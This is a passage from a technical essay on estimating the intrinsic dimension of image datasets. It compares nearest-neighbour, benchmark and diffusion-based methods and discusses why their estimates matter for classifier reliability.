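Suppose an image has its four nearest neighbours at distances 5, 8, 9 and 10. With k = 4, the logarithms of 10/5, 10/8 and 10/9 are 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105. Their average is 0.341, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.341, or 2.9. A second image has neighbours at 8, 9, 9.5 and 10, which are nearer the edge of the ball that contains them. Its logarithms average 0.127, so its estimated dimension is 7.9.

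The estimate from a single image is very noisy, with a standard deviation of about $d/\sqrt{k-3}$ by Levina and Bickel's approximation, or 6 for d = 26 and k = 20. They therefore averaged the estimates over all images, which would give 5.4 for the two above. This average is too high when k is small, because each estimate is the inverse of a noisy number, and inverting exaggerates the large results. The expected estimate is (k − 1)/(k − 2) times d, which is 2d for k = 3 and 1.06d for k = 20.

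MacKay and Ghahramani proposed a correction in 2005, which Pope and colleagues adopted. It averages the logarithms over all n images first and inverts only once:

$$\hat d_k=\frac{n}{m_k(x_1)+m_k(x_2)+\dots+m_k(x_n)}.$$

For the two images, the result is 4.3. With thousands of images, the errors from chance become small. The remaining errors occur when the assumptions don't hold, for example when the density changes or the surface bends within the ball.

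### Using only two neighbours

The smaller the ball, the safer these assumptions are. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, therefore use only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the two nearest neighbours. Their estimator, TwoNN, depends on the ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$. Given the second neighbour's distance, the first is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. It lies within $r_2/m$ of the centre with probability $m^{-d}$, so

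$$P(\mu>m)=m^{-d}.$$

Half of all images should therefore have a ratio above $2^{1/d}$. This threshold is 1.12 for the chair's six dimensions, 1.027 for 26 dimensions and 1.016 for 43. Distinguishing 26 dimensions from 43 requires detecting the difference between a typical gap of 2.7% and one of 1.6%.

To find d, Facco and colleagues compute μ for every image, sort the values, and plot $-\log(1-F)$ against log μ, where F is the share of images with a ratio no larger than μ. The points should lie on a straight line through the origin with slope d. Because the largest ratios can distort the slope, Facco and colleagues leave out the top 10%. As Schulte and Rügamer point out, TwoNN is the MLE with k = 2, and both methods estimate the same pointwise dimension, differing only in the fitting.

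At very short distances, noise dominates the ratios. Facco and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate on random subsets of the data. Neighbours are farther apart in smaller subsets, so if the estimate stays constant over a range of subset sizes, it should give the dimension at a scale larger than the noise. For 1,032 handwritten 2s, they found a plateau at 13.4 for subsets of 300 to 500 images, and a higher value on the full set. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) instead reaches larger scales by comparing more distant neighbours, which makes the estimate more robust to noise.

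In high dimensions, however, taking subsets of the images barely changes the distance scale. With $n$ images in $d$ dimensions, neighbour distances shrink roughly as $n^{-1/d}$, so at $d = 13.4$ they are only 4% larger with 300 images than with 500. A plateau over such a narrow range is weak evidence of a stable dimension. In 26 dimensions, even increasing the number of images from a thousand to a million brings neighbours only about 23% closer.

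### Early measurements

The first studies looked at tiny pieces of images or at very simple scenes. Lee, Pedersen and Mumford (2003), in *The Nonlinear Statistics of High-contrast Patches in Natural Images*, examined patches of 3 by 3 pixels and found most of them in clusters and on curved surfaces of low dimension. The later study that found the Klein bottle also used high-contrast patches of this size. *An Analysis on Natural Image Small Patches* finds the same shape in subsets of patches of 8 by 8 and 9 by 9 pixels, but the rest of the patches could have a higher dimension. Selecting for high contrast also favours edges over plain areas such as sky.

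Levina and Bickel applied their estimator to whole images. They got 4.3 for the 698 pictures of a sculpted face, a set many researchers consider three-dimensional, and Facco and colleagues later got 3.5 with TwoNN. For a video of a hand rotating along a single path, which has one degree of freedom, Levina and Bickel got 3.1. They considered this reasonable because representing all the poses takes several basic views. But the number of basic views depends on how many directions the curve formed by the images bends into, and a curve has dimension one however much it bends. The excess more likely comes from camera noise or from frames too far apart to capture the bends.

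An older method, the correlation dimension, supports the noise explanation. The number of image pairs closer than a distance r is plotted against r on logarithmic axes, and the slope is the dimension. For the hand video, Levina and Bickel found two straight stretches in this plot, with a slope of 19.7 at short distances and 3.9 at longer ones.

### Seven image datasets

Later researchers most often use the measurements by Pope and colleagues as their reference. Pope and colleagues applied the corrected MLE to seven standard datasets. For the largest, they averaged over a random sample of images but still searched the whole dataset for neighbours, so the expected result is unchanged.

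| Dataset | Contents | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | house numbers | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CelebA | celebrity faces | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | everyday scenes | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
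| ImageNet | varied photographs, 1,000 classes | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

All of these estimates are far below the number of pixel values per image, which is 784 for MNIST, 3,072 for the two CIFAR datasets and 150,528 for ImageNet. The order is mostly as expected, with digits lowest and varied photographs highest. Pope and colleagues state that the ranking does not depend on k, but CelebA is below CIFAR-100 for k = 3 and above it for k = 10. CIFAR-100 is also consistently below CIFAR-10, despite having ten times as many classes.

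The growth of the estimates with k is suspicious, because if the assumptions held, the average logarithm would be 1/d for every k. The ImageNet estimate rises by two thirds between k = 3 and k = 20. The change in scale hardly explains this, since in 43 dimensions the twentieth neighbour is only about 5% further away than the third.

Most of the increase follows the factor (k − 2)/(k − 1), which is 0.50, 0.75, 0.89 and 0.95 for the four values of k. Dividing by this factor changes the ImageNet estimates to 52, 51, 48 and 45, and the MNIST estimates to 14, 15, 14 and 14. The CelebA estimates still rise considerably. This pattern would arise if the calculation corrected the same bias twice, by averaging before inverting and also by dividing by k − 2, Levina and Bickel's suggested remedy for individual estimates. Pope and colleagues' printed formula divides by k − 1, so the double correction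 is only an inference from their numbers. If it is right, the method's estimate for ImageNet is about 45 to 52, and the published lower end of 26 is an artefact.

Halving the error in estimating a density with two derivatives takes 268 million times as many images at d = 52 and 33,000 times as many at d = 26.

Pope and colleagues also measured five random pairs of classes from each of four datasets, with all the images resized to 32 by 32 pixels, and got lower estimates. Depending on k, the averages were 7.5 to 10.9 for MNIST, 8.5 to 13.2 for SVHN, 11.4 to 18.3 for CIFAR-10 and 15.4 to 21.6 for ImageNet. For ImageNet, both the resolution and the subset changed, so these figures don't show the effect of resolution alone. CIFAR-10 images are already 32 by 32 pixels, so resizing cannot explain their lower values.

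Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, report that the estimated dimension does not depend on image resolution. This suggests the smaller selection of images caused most of the drop for ImageNet too. If so, the dimension estimated for a whole dataset may not apply to a classifier for only a few of its classes.

### Four methods on the same images

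Other estimators give very different answers on the same images. Pope and colleagues compared the MLE with TwoNN, GeoMLE and a graph-distance method. GeoMLE repeats the MLE with neighbourhoods of different sizes and fits a polynomial to the results to correct for curvature and uneven density. The graph-distance method links each image to its nearest neighbours, measures the shortest paths along these links, and finds the dimension in which points on a sphere would have similar distances.

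| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE, k = 5 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| GeoMLE | 25 | 21 | 93 | 96 |
| TwoNN | 15 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Graph distance | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

For CIFAR-10, the highest estimate is almost 14 times the lowest. If the density has two derivatives, halving the error in estimating it would take 45 times as many images at d = 7, about 5,800 times as many at d = 21, and $10^{15}$ times as many at d = 96.

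The methods also rank the datasets' complexity differently. TwoNN gives handwritten digits a higher dimension than colour photographs, and the graph-distance method gives them almost the same dimension. Pope and colleagues' stronger reason for preferring the MLE is that it did best on artificial images whose dimension they could control. They also prefer it partly because the other results contradict intuition, but intuition only suggests which datasets should have higher dimensions. GeoMLE's results roughly follow that order too, so intuition is no help in choosing between estimates of 21 and 96.

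Researchers in this field often choose a method by its results on one kind of data. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) notes that there are many estimators but little guidance on using them reliably.

### Medical images

Konz and Mazurowski asked whether medical images differ from ordinary photographs in dimension. They estimated the dimension of seven radiology datasets of MRI scans, CT scans and X-rays, and of ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST. They used both the MLE at k = 20 and TwoNN, on samples of 500 to 1,750 images from each dataset. Dimensions varied within both groups, and neither group was consistently higher.

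Konz and Mazurowski introduce a measure called label sharpness, which is high when very similar images have different labels. It was about two and a half times as high for the medical datasets as for the natural ones. In medical datasets, a healthy scan and a diseased one may differ only by a small tumour. Within each group, classifiers made larger errors on datasets of higher dimension, but the errors rose much faster with dimension for medical images. At a similar dimension and sample size, classifiers usually did much worse on medical images. Konz and Mazurowski attribute this gap at least partly to label sharpness.

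The dimension of a dataset is therefore a poor guide to a classifier's failure probability. The dimension depends only on the images, while the failure probability also depends on how finely the correct labels divide them.

### Sensor noise in low light

The same scenes can have very different estimated dimensions depending on the light. For *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) built scale models of a city, a forest, a desert and open countryside, and filmed them on a precisely controlled turntable. They repeated each motion under reference light and at five standard night light levels, from a full moon to an overcast sky without a moon. The frames match to within a pixel, so only the light and its effects on the camera differ.

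In reference light, TwoNN gave a dimension of 3.1 and the MLE with k = 5 gave 2.2. The estimates stayed at those values at the brightest night level, then rose to about 7 at the second, 20 at the third and between 31 and 36 at the darkest. Rueff and colleagues attribute the rise to sensor noise, which adds random variation at the short distances that nearest-neighbour methods use. Over the same night levels, the correlation between each frame and its reference fell from 0.99 to 0.23.

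The scenes gained no degrees of freedom as the light faded, so a higher estimate does not always mean more varied content. The figure of 36 is not the dimension of the noise either, because independent noise in every pixel varies along every dimension of pixel space.

Estimating the distribution of a noisy dataset may also require fewer images than its dimension suggests. An engineer who knows how the sensor's noise behaves could learn the distribution of scenes from clean images and then calculate the effect of the noise.

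### Different dimensions in different classes

The estimates so far give each dataset a single dimension. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that this is unrealistic, since a handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a 1. They propose the union of manifolds hypothesis, in which images lie on several separate manifolds that may have different dimensions. Classes roughly indicate which images share a manifold. One can gradually turn any 2 into any other 2 while keeping it a 2, but turning a 2 into an 8 would probably produce intermediate shapes that are neither.

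To test whether the pieces are separate, Brown and colleagues compared a single generative model with a separate model for each class. Generative models such as VAEs and GANs apply a continuous function to a connected latent space, so the set of images each one produces is connected. If the real images lie on separate pieces, a single model has to fill the gaps with false images, which the separate models avoid. With the same total computation, the separate models achieved a lower (better) Fréchet Inception Distance on four of five datasets. On MNIST, the distance fell from 19.1 to 13.5, while splitting the images at random raised it to 23.7. The exception was CIFAR-100, which has only 500 images per class.

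Brown and colleagues call separate pieces the simplest explanation, but a network may learn one class more easily than ten for other reasons. No finite sample can show whether the pieces are truly separate or connected by a thin region of very rare images.

They then applied the corrected MLE to each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN. To rule out chance, they repeated the estimates on 11 random subsets of each class. The estimates varied much less between subsets of the same class than between classes, again except in SVHN. This check doesn't rule out systematic errors, which could also differ between classes. The estimates were mostly stable when k changed, which is further reason to doubt that the steep rise in Pope and colleagues' figures comes from the images.

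Rueff and colleagues report no evidence of separate manifolds in their low-light data. They base this on the differences between light levels, which noise explains, and not on a comparison of scenes, so their result doesn't contradict the findings on classes.

### Different dimensions within a class

The dimension may also change within a class. In *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues (2015) estimated the dimension around each of 10,000 MNIST digits from its 1,000 nearest neighbours. The estimates averaged 6.3, with a standard deviation of 2.7. By their formula, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.2, so most of the spread must have another source. They conclude that one global value is generally not enough to describe real data. The average is also half of what Pope and colleagues found for MNIST with 20 neighbours, so the estimate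 depends on the size of the neighbourhood too.

*CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data* (Wang and Wang, 2024) gives a simple example of how dimension can change within a dataset. The dataset has 50,000 drawn images of a rectangle and a disk, with one number controlling the rectangle's size and position and another controlling the disk's. The images are two-dimensional where both numbers have a visible effect, but one number has no visible effect where the disk covers the rectangle or one shape leaves the frame. About 27% of the images had an estimated dimension below 1.5 and lay along curves connected to the two-dimensional part.

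The chair's six pose coordinates would likewise have no effect on the photograph if a closed door hid the chair, and most would have none if it were so far away that it covered only a few pixels. Wang and Wang also mention optional details, such as a beard in a portrait, and lights whose effects are visible only on some objects.

They therefore propose that images lie near CW complexes, which are shapes glued together from pieces of different dimensions, such as a sheet with a wire attached. Unlike the union of manifolds, a CW complex can change dimension within one connected piece, a case that Brown and colleagues acknowledge their hypothesis does not cover.

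To test for such changes, Wang and Wang measure how much the average logarithm $m_k(x)$ varies from image to image. On a manifold of constant dimension, it is the mean of k − 1 independent random terms, each with mean 1/d and variance $1/d^2$. Its variance is then $1/((k-1)d^2)$, so

$$I_k=\frac{(k-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(m_k)}{\big(\mathrm{mean}(m_k)\big)^2}$$

should be about 1 whatever the dimension. It was close to 1 for points on random ellipsoids, and 17 for the rectangle and disk with k = 100. For real images, Wang and Wang calculated it within single classes of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN, both CIFAR datasets and ImageNet. Every class they tested was well above 1.

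These results show that single classes do not fit a model with one dimension and a locally constant density, but they do not show which assumption is wrong. Uneven density within a neighbourhood also increases the variation, and the ellipsoids do not test for this because their densities were smooth. The derivation also assumes that the neighbours are a very small part of the class, but in CIFAR-100, 100 neighbours are a fifth of it. The rectangle and disk are stronger evidence that the dimension can change, because the way those images were made explains why it does.

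### The meaning of a single number

When the dimension varies, the corrected MLE averages estimates of 1/d and then inverts, so the result is the harmonic mean of the local dimensions, in which low values count most. This can be misleading. Brown and colleagues used a GAN to generate 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers, for which the MLE gave 22. They generated another 64,000 with all but one of the GAN's inputs set to zero, and the MLE gave 3. For the combined set it gave 5, which is close to the harmonic mean of 5.3 but does not describe either half.

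The Hausdorff dimension, which Schulte and Rügamer also discuss, gives a different answer. It assigns one number to a whole set, and for a union of manifolds that number is the largest of their dimensions. For the two groups of retrievers, it would be 22 if the separate estimates are right. The largest dimension also determines how fast the worst-case error falls once the sample is large enough.

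The difference between the average and maximum dimension can seriously affect a reliability claim. Suppose that 90% of the images a classifier receives come from a part of the distribution with dimension 10, and 10% from a part with dimension 40. The corrected MLE would give about 11 even if every local estimate were exact. If the density has two derivatives, halving the error in its estimate takes 128 times as many images in the first part and 4 million times as many in the second. If the assessor learns the first part perfectly and nothing about the second except its share, the calculated failure probability can be wrong by up to ten percentage points.

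An assessor would therefore need to know how the dimension varies across the operational profile, particularly where it is highest. The estimates are also least reliable there, since Levina and Bickel found that their method underestimates the dimension by more as the true dimension rises.

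## Tests of the distance-based estimators on data of known dimension

Nobody knows the true dimension of ImageNet, so researchers test the estimators on data they have constructed to have a known dimension. The estimators do well when that dimension is low. At the dimensions reported for varied photographs, they usually underestimate it, and the error grows with the true dimension.

### Images made from a known number of controls

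In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation of Submanifolds in Rd* (2005), Hein and Audibert generated sets of 10,000 images of the digit 1. Two controls moved the digit across the image, and others rotated it, thickened its line or added a bar at its foot. Their estimator, a refinement of the correlation dimension, gave 2, 3, 5 and 5 for sets with two, three, four and five controls. On spheres sampled at only 1,000 points, it found the right dimension in all 90 trials for a three-dimensional sphere but in only 50 of 90 for a nine-dimensional one. Most of the wrong answers for the higher-dimensional spheres were one too low.

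Pope and colleagues ran a similar test on realistic pictures. They took BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, set all but ten of its 128 inputs to zero, and generated pictures of basenji dogs. As the number of pictures grew, the MLE settled near 10. For several other classes, including coffee, it stayed below 10 for every k they tried.

The dimension of the generated images can't exceed the number of free inputs, so any estimate above that number must be wrong. With 10 free inputs, an estimate below 10 may still be correct, because the dimension is lower if an input has no visible effect or if two inputs have the same effect.

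Pope and colleagues then varied the number of free inputs, with 10,000 basenji pictures each time.

| Free inputs | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 18.2 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 27.1 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 31.7 | 31.3 |

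With eight inputs and k = 20, the estimate is 11.8, although the pictures can have at most eight dimensions. With many inputs, the estimates stop rising. They are the same for 64 and 128 inputs, so an estimate of about 32 could come from pictures with 32 dimensions or far more. This plateau casts doubt on the estimate of 43 for ImageNet, which is in the same range. ImageNet has 128 times as many images as the control, so its plateau should be higher, but nobody has run the control at that size.

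The table also supports the suspicion that Pope and colleagues corrected for the same bias twice. Dividing the estimates for eight inputs by (k − 2)/(k − 1) removes almost all of the dependence on k and gives 12.2, 12.4, 12.5 and 12.5 for the four values of k. If they did correct twice, the good results at small k come partly from two errors that cancel. With k = 4, for example, the published estimate for eight inputs is 8.2, but it would be 12.3 without the extra factor.

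### Why the estimates fall short

The nearest-neighbour formulas assume that the density and the direction of the surface barely change between an image and its neighbours. In high dimensions, the neighbours are too far away for this to hold. If n points fill a d-dimensional region evenly, a point's nearest neighbour is about $n^{-1/d}$ of the region's width away. For the 1.28 million images in ImageNet, that fraction is 0.10 if d is 6, 0.58 if d is 26 and 0.72 if d is 43. Bringing the nearest neighbour within a tenth of the width would take about $10^{26}$ images in 26 dimensions and $10^{43}$ in 43.

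At such distances, a growing ball soon extends past the edge of the data or reaches a region where the surface curves away. The number of neighbours inside it then grows more slowly than $t^d$, so the estimate is too low.

A sphere shows the size of the effect, because its density is constant and it has no edge. Let θ be the angle between a point and its neighbours, as seen from the centre. In high dimensions, the number of points within that angle grows roughly as $\sin^d\theta/\cos\theta$, while their straight-line distance grows as $\sin(\theta/2)$. Comparing the two growth rates shows that the MLE gives about

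$$\hat d\approx\frac{2\cos\theta}{1+\cos\theta}\,d,$$

plus a correction of a few dimensions at most of the sizes considered here. For very close neighbours the factor is 1. At 60 degrees, where the neighbours are as far away as the sphere's radius, it is two thirds.

With 1.28 million points and k = 20, this calculation gives an estimate of about 43 for a sphere of 60 dimensions, so the true dimension of ImageNet could be considerably higher than the published figure. Halving the error in estimating a density with two derivatives would take 12 million times as many images at d = 43 and 4 billion times as many at d = 60. But real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and the basenji pictures show that the MLE can also overestimate the dimension, so 60 is not a corrected estimate for ImageNet.

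The same calculation for 10,000 points gives estimates of 14, 23, 38 and 60 for spheres of 16, 32, 64 and 128 dimensions. So a shortage of points can explain why the GAN estimate for 64 inputs is so low, but not why it is no higher for 128. The additional inputs may have little effect on the pictures, at least compared with the others.

### Adding noise of known dimension

In a second control, Pope and colleagues added noise from a cube of known dimension to CIFAR-10, whose estimated dimension at k = 5 was 21. This avoids the uncertainty about the generator, because the cube's dimension sets a lower limit on the dimension of the noisy images.

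| Dimensions of the noise | Estimate, k = 5 |
|---|---|
| 256 | 27.6 |
| 512 | 42.5 |
| 1,024 | 78.3 |
| 1,536 | 110.2 |
| 2,048 | 153.4 |
| 2,560 | 196.6 |

The last estimate is about 8% of the true minimum. The first estimate may be more relevant to photographs, since adding 256 dimensions raised it by less than seven. Pope and colleagues expected it to be too low because differences between the pictures can still dominate the distances, and there were too few images to reveal the other variation. Ordinary photographs could also vary slightly in hundreds of directions, for example in texture, with little effect on the estimate. Whether those directions matter depends on the classifier, because a small change in texture might cause an error.

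Pope and colleagues also used a dataset called FONTS, made by transforming a fixed collection of printed characters. The estimates at k = 5 were 3.2 with no transformations and 5.9, 7.8, 8.8 and 9.4 with one, two, three and four. They rose with each added transformation, as they should, but by smaller amounts each time. The estimate of 3.2 also shows the effect of scale, since a finite collection of characters has dimension zero but looks like a three-dimensional set at the distances between its members.

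### The Eckmann–Ruelle limit

Physicists met the same problem when they measured the dimension of chaotic systems from recorded data. Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, derived a limit on the dimension that a given number of points can reveal. Measuring a correlation dimension means counting close pairs, so the data must contain some. Among n points there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and a share of roughly $\rho^d$ of them lie within a fraction ρ of the data's width. Leaving out the factor of two, at least one such pair exists only if

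$$d\le\frac{2\log n}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

*Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021), a review of these methods, uses ρ = 0.1, which gives a limit of 8 for 10,000 points and 12 for ImageNet. Estimating a correlation dimension of 26 would take $10^{13}$ images, and one of 43 about $3\times10^{21}$. The review also gives a slightly more lenient rule of thumb, that estimating a dimension x with 95% confidence takes about $10^{2+0.4x}$ points, or 2.5 trillion for 26 dimensions.

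The limit applies directly to the correlation dimension. The MLE and TwoNN can return larger numbers because they use neighbours at any distance. If they required a typical image to have a neighbour within a tenth of the width of the data, their limit would be half as high, or about 6 for ImageNet, because each image has only n possible neighbours. Larger estimates from these methods assume that neighbours at half the width of the data still behave like close ones.

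### Benchmarks on mathematical surfaces

Researchers also compare estimators on spheres, cubes, twisted strips and other surfaces of known dimension. Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux (2025), in *Manifold Dimension Estimation*, tested eight methods, repeating each experiment 100 times. With 1,000 points on spheres of 2 to 20 dimensions, five of the eight, including the MLE and TwoNN, underestimated the dimension by more as it increased. Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux attribute this to the growing number of directions in which the surface curves. But the same happened on solid balls, which are flat, so curvature can't be the main cause.

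The other three methods stayed accurate on the spheres. Two use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a group of points varies most. Local PCA applies it to each point's neighbours and counts the directions with substantial variation, and CA-PCA also corrects for curvature. The third, DANCo, compares the data with simulated points. All three underestimated the dimension when the points were unevenly spread over high-dimensional surfaces, as photographs probably are. Noise degraded the best methods most, and more data did not help.

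Accuracy on these surfaces did not extend to images. CA-PCA was almost unbiased on most of the noiseless, evenly covered surfaces with 2,000 points. But it estimated 26 dimensions for the 698 pictures of a sculpted face, which researchers believe to have three, and 85 for handwritten 1s, where other methods gave 8 to 15. Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux suggest that many small variations across thousands of pixels add up to false dimensions. Pope and colleagues found that GeoMLE was accurate on high-dimensional cubes. On the basenji pictures with ten free inputs, however, the estimates from GeoMLE and TwoNN were far too high, and those from the graph-distance method were far too low.

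Rankings also depend on the choice of surfaces and settings. Local PCA was among the best methods in the tests by Bi and Lafaye de Micheaux. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) compared ten methods on 24 surfaces in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, and local PCA came last, with an average error of 50%. DANCo came first with 6%, followed by TwoNN with 11%, and the MLE had an error of 19%. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* finds that researchers often fit an estimator's settings too closely to the benchmark, so the estimator may be less accurate on other data.

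Most standard surfaces are also more regular than a surface of images is likely to be. A sphere bends equally in every direction, whereas turning an object may change its picture much more abruptly than dimming the light. In *HomID*, Das, Iosue and Albert (2025) built a benchmark from surfaces that look the same from every point but bend differently in different directions. One is the set of all flat subspaces of a given dimension through a fixed point. The density is the same everywhere on these surfaces, so the benchmark separates the effect of uneven bending from that of uneven sampling.

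Six estimators generally did worse on these surfaces than on spheres with the same intrinsic and ambient dimensions. The average error was 12% for both TwoNN and local PCA, 19% for the MLE and 75% for the correlation dimension. DANCo was off by 13% to 19% on four of the five types of surface and by 547% on the fifth. On one type, every method except the correlation dimension had small errors, and Das and colleagues don't know why. They also caution that the association they found between uneven bending and error is not a full causal explanation.

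Estimators with stronger guarantees continue to appear. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) prove that their estimator converges to the true dimension whatever distribution generates the data. But convergence describes the limit of an infinitely large sample, and in a sample of a million images the neighbours are just as far apart whichever estimator is used.

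### Corrections for undersampled data

Some methods do not need close neighbours because they make further assumptions about the data. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* (Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo, 2019) uses the distances between all pairs of points. The method centres the data, scales every point to the same distance from the centre, and fits the formula for the distances between random points on a sphere. In high dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, and the angle varies less as the dimension grows. The spread of the distances therefore indicates the dimension, even when no two points are close.

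On cubes of 5 to 1,000 dimensions, 100 points were enough to bring the average error to about 1%. The method also works with fewer points than dimensions because it assumes that the data vary about equally in all directions and lie on a nearly flat surface.

The method can give the wrong dimension when data vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose data vary independently in 100 directions, with a variance of 1 in ten of them and 0.01 in the other ninety. The spread of the angles is almost the same as for data that vary equally in 12 directions, so the method would give about 12 instead of 100. For curved surfaces, Erba and colleagues apply the method to small neighbourhoods and look for a stable result. On a strongly curved six-dimensional surface in 12-dimensional space, the local estimates still ranged from 6 to 12.

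For each candidate dimension, DANCo simulates as many points as the dataset contains, spread evenly through a ball of that dimension. It then picks the dimension whose simulated points best match the data in the distances and angles between neighbours. Undersampling affects both the real and the simulated data, so much of the error cancels if the real data resemble the simulated ball.

Huang and colleagues drew points from a 70-dimensional normal distribution and multiplied each by a random factor, which leaves the dimension at 70. DANCo estimated the dimension as 22.8. A version that ignores the average angle but still uses the variation in the angles gave 66.7. When Huang and colleagues divided out the random factors, the original method gave 71.9.

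The random factors resemble differences in contrast between photographs. A low-contrast photograph lies closer to the average image, which makes it a near neighbour of many others and changes the angles between neighbours. For ImageNet's pictures of koalas, DANCo estimated a dimension of 25, TwoNN 31 and the modified version 45. After Huang and colleagues equalised the pictures' brightness and contrast, DANCo estimated 72 and the modified version 70.

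### Estimates that rise when the dimension cannot

Equalising brightness and contrast can't increase the dimension of the koala pictures. It removes two ways in which they differ and, provided no picture is almost uniform, magnifies any remaining small difference by at most a fixed factor. Schulte and Rügamer prove that such a transformation, called a Lipschitz map, never increases the pointwise dimension. If distances grow by at most a factor of L, every image within distance r of x ends up within Lr of the transformed x, so the ball of radius Lr contains at least as much probability as the original ball did. In the limit as r shrinks to zero, the factor L has no effect on the dimension, and the new dimension therefore can't exceed the old one.

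The increase from 25 to 72 must therefore come from how the estimator responds to distances and angles. Either number could be far from the true dimension.

Schulte and Rügamer apply their result to the layers of neural networks. Nearly every layer is a Lipschitz map, so the true dimension cannot rise as images pass through the network. But earlier studies using TwoNN found that the estimated dimension rises over the first layers and falls later. Schulte and Rügamer also saw estimates rise within single ImageNet classes, so a mixture of classes with different dimensions doesn't explain the rise.

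The bias in nearest-neighbour estimates doesn't preserve the order of the true dimensions here, so the estimates can't be relied on to compare datasets or layers. Researchers often use them this way even when they accept that the numbers are too low. On data of known dimension, Schulte and Rügamer also found that the TwoNN and MLE estimates fell further below the true dimension as it rose.

Their proof concerns the dimension at vanishingly small distances. A layer can magnify faint details until they affect the distances between neighbours, so an increase in the estimate may reflect a real change at the scale of the measurement. But an estimate that depends on how strongly a layer magnifies details can't be used in a theoretical rate as a fixed property of the images.

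### Classifiers and the number of training images

Intrinsic dimension may affect learning even if the estimates are unreliable. To test this, Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish GAN pictures of basenjis from GAN pictures of beagles. The GAN had 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. All pictures were 32 by 32 pixels, and every classifier was a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. They increased the number of training pictures and measured the error on 1,700 others. With more free inputs, the classifier needed more training pictures to reach the same error.

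They then kept all 128 inputs free and varied the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels per side, which multiplies the number of pixels by 256. This had little or no effect on the number of training pictures needed. However, they enlarged the pictures by repeating pixels, which adds no information. The test therefore shows that redundant pixels do little harm, but not what happens when a sharper camera records new detail.

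The results were less consistent for real images. For pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the number of training images needed generally rose with the estimated dimension. But some of the curves crossed when there were few training images, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 differed less than their estimates suggested. Pope and colleagues conclude that dimension affects how many images are needed but is not the only influence. Adding noise of higher dimension to CIFAR-10 increased the number needed, though noise also makes pictures harder to recognise for other reasons.

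These experiments concern classification, which can be much easier than learning a density. Suppose a classifier must decide whether the chair is in the left or right half of the photograph. If it can extract the chair's horizontal position, it only has to find one boundary value. With n labelled photographs whose horizontal positions are evenly spread, it can locate the boundary to within about 1/n. The other five pose coordinates don't matter for this task, but a density estimate has to capture how all six vary together.

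A classifier can also be equally accurate under very different operational profiles. The floor robot rarely sees the chair from above and the ceiling camera usually does, but the correct labels are the same for both. Even if a network labels every view correctly, its labels contain no information about how often each view occurs. Low test error after training on a million images therefore does not limit the error of a density estimated from those images.

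## Dimension measured with trained diffusion models

Nearest-neighbour estimators need close neighbours, and no image dataset has them in high dimensions. Since 2022, researchers have tried to avoid this problem by using a trained generative model instead. The model learns how the density of the images changes as noise is added, and the intrinsic dimension determines how fast that density changes. For photographs, the estimates are often far higher than the nearest-neighbour ones and depend heavily on the amount of noise.

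### How noise reveals the dimension

Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation δ to every pixel value of every image. The noisy images have an ordinary density in pixel space, $\rho_\delta$, even if the clean images lie on a surface. The noise spreads the probability over a distance of about δ in each of the D − d directions perpendicular to the surface. It changes the distribution along the surface little, because each place gains about as much probability from its surroundings as it loses. The density at a clean image is therefore roughly proportional to $1/\delta^{D-d}$.

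Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues (2022), in *LIDL*, illustrate this with three distributions in a plane. Doubling the noise leaves the density unchanged in the middle of a square, halves it in the middle of a line segment, and quarters it at a single point. In general, they prove that for small δ

$$\log\rho_\delta(x)=(d-D)\log\delta+\text{a bounded term}.$$

The LIDL method adds noise to the data at several levels and trains a normalizing flow, a generative model that can compute densities, on each noisy dataset. It then fits a straight line to the log density at x against log δ and adds D to the slope.

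The slope has to be extremely accurate. For the chair photographs it should be −150,522, so an error of 0.01% would change the estimated dimension by 15, more than twice the true value of six.

When Tempczyk and colleagues used exact densities instead of learned ones, the average error was below 0.0001, even for distributions with 4,000 dimensions. With trained flows and 10,000 points, most estimates were within about 5% of the true dimension, while nearly all the other methods failed above 100 dimensions.

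### The normal-bundle method

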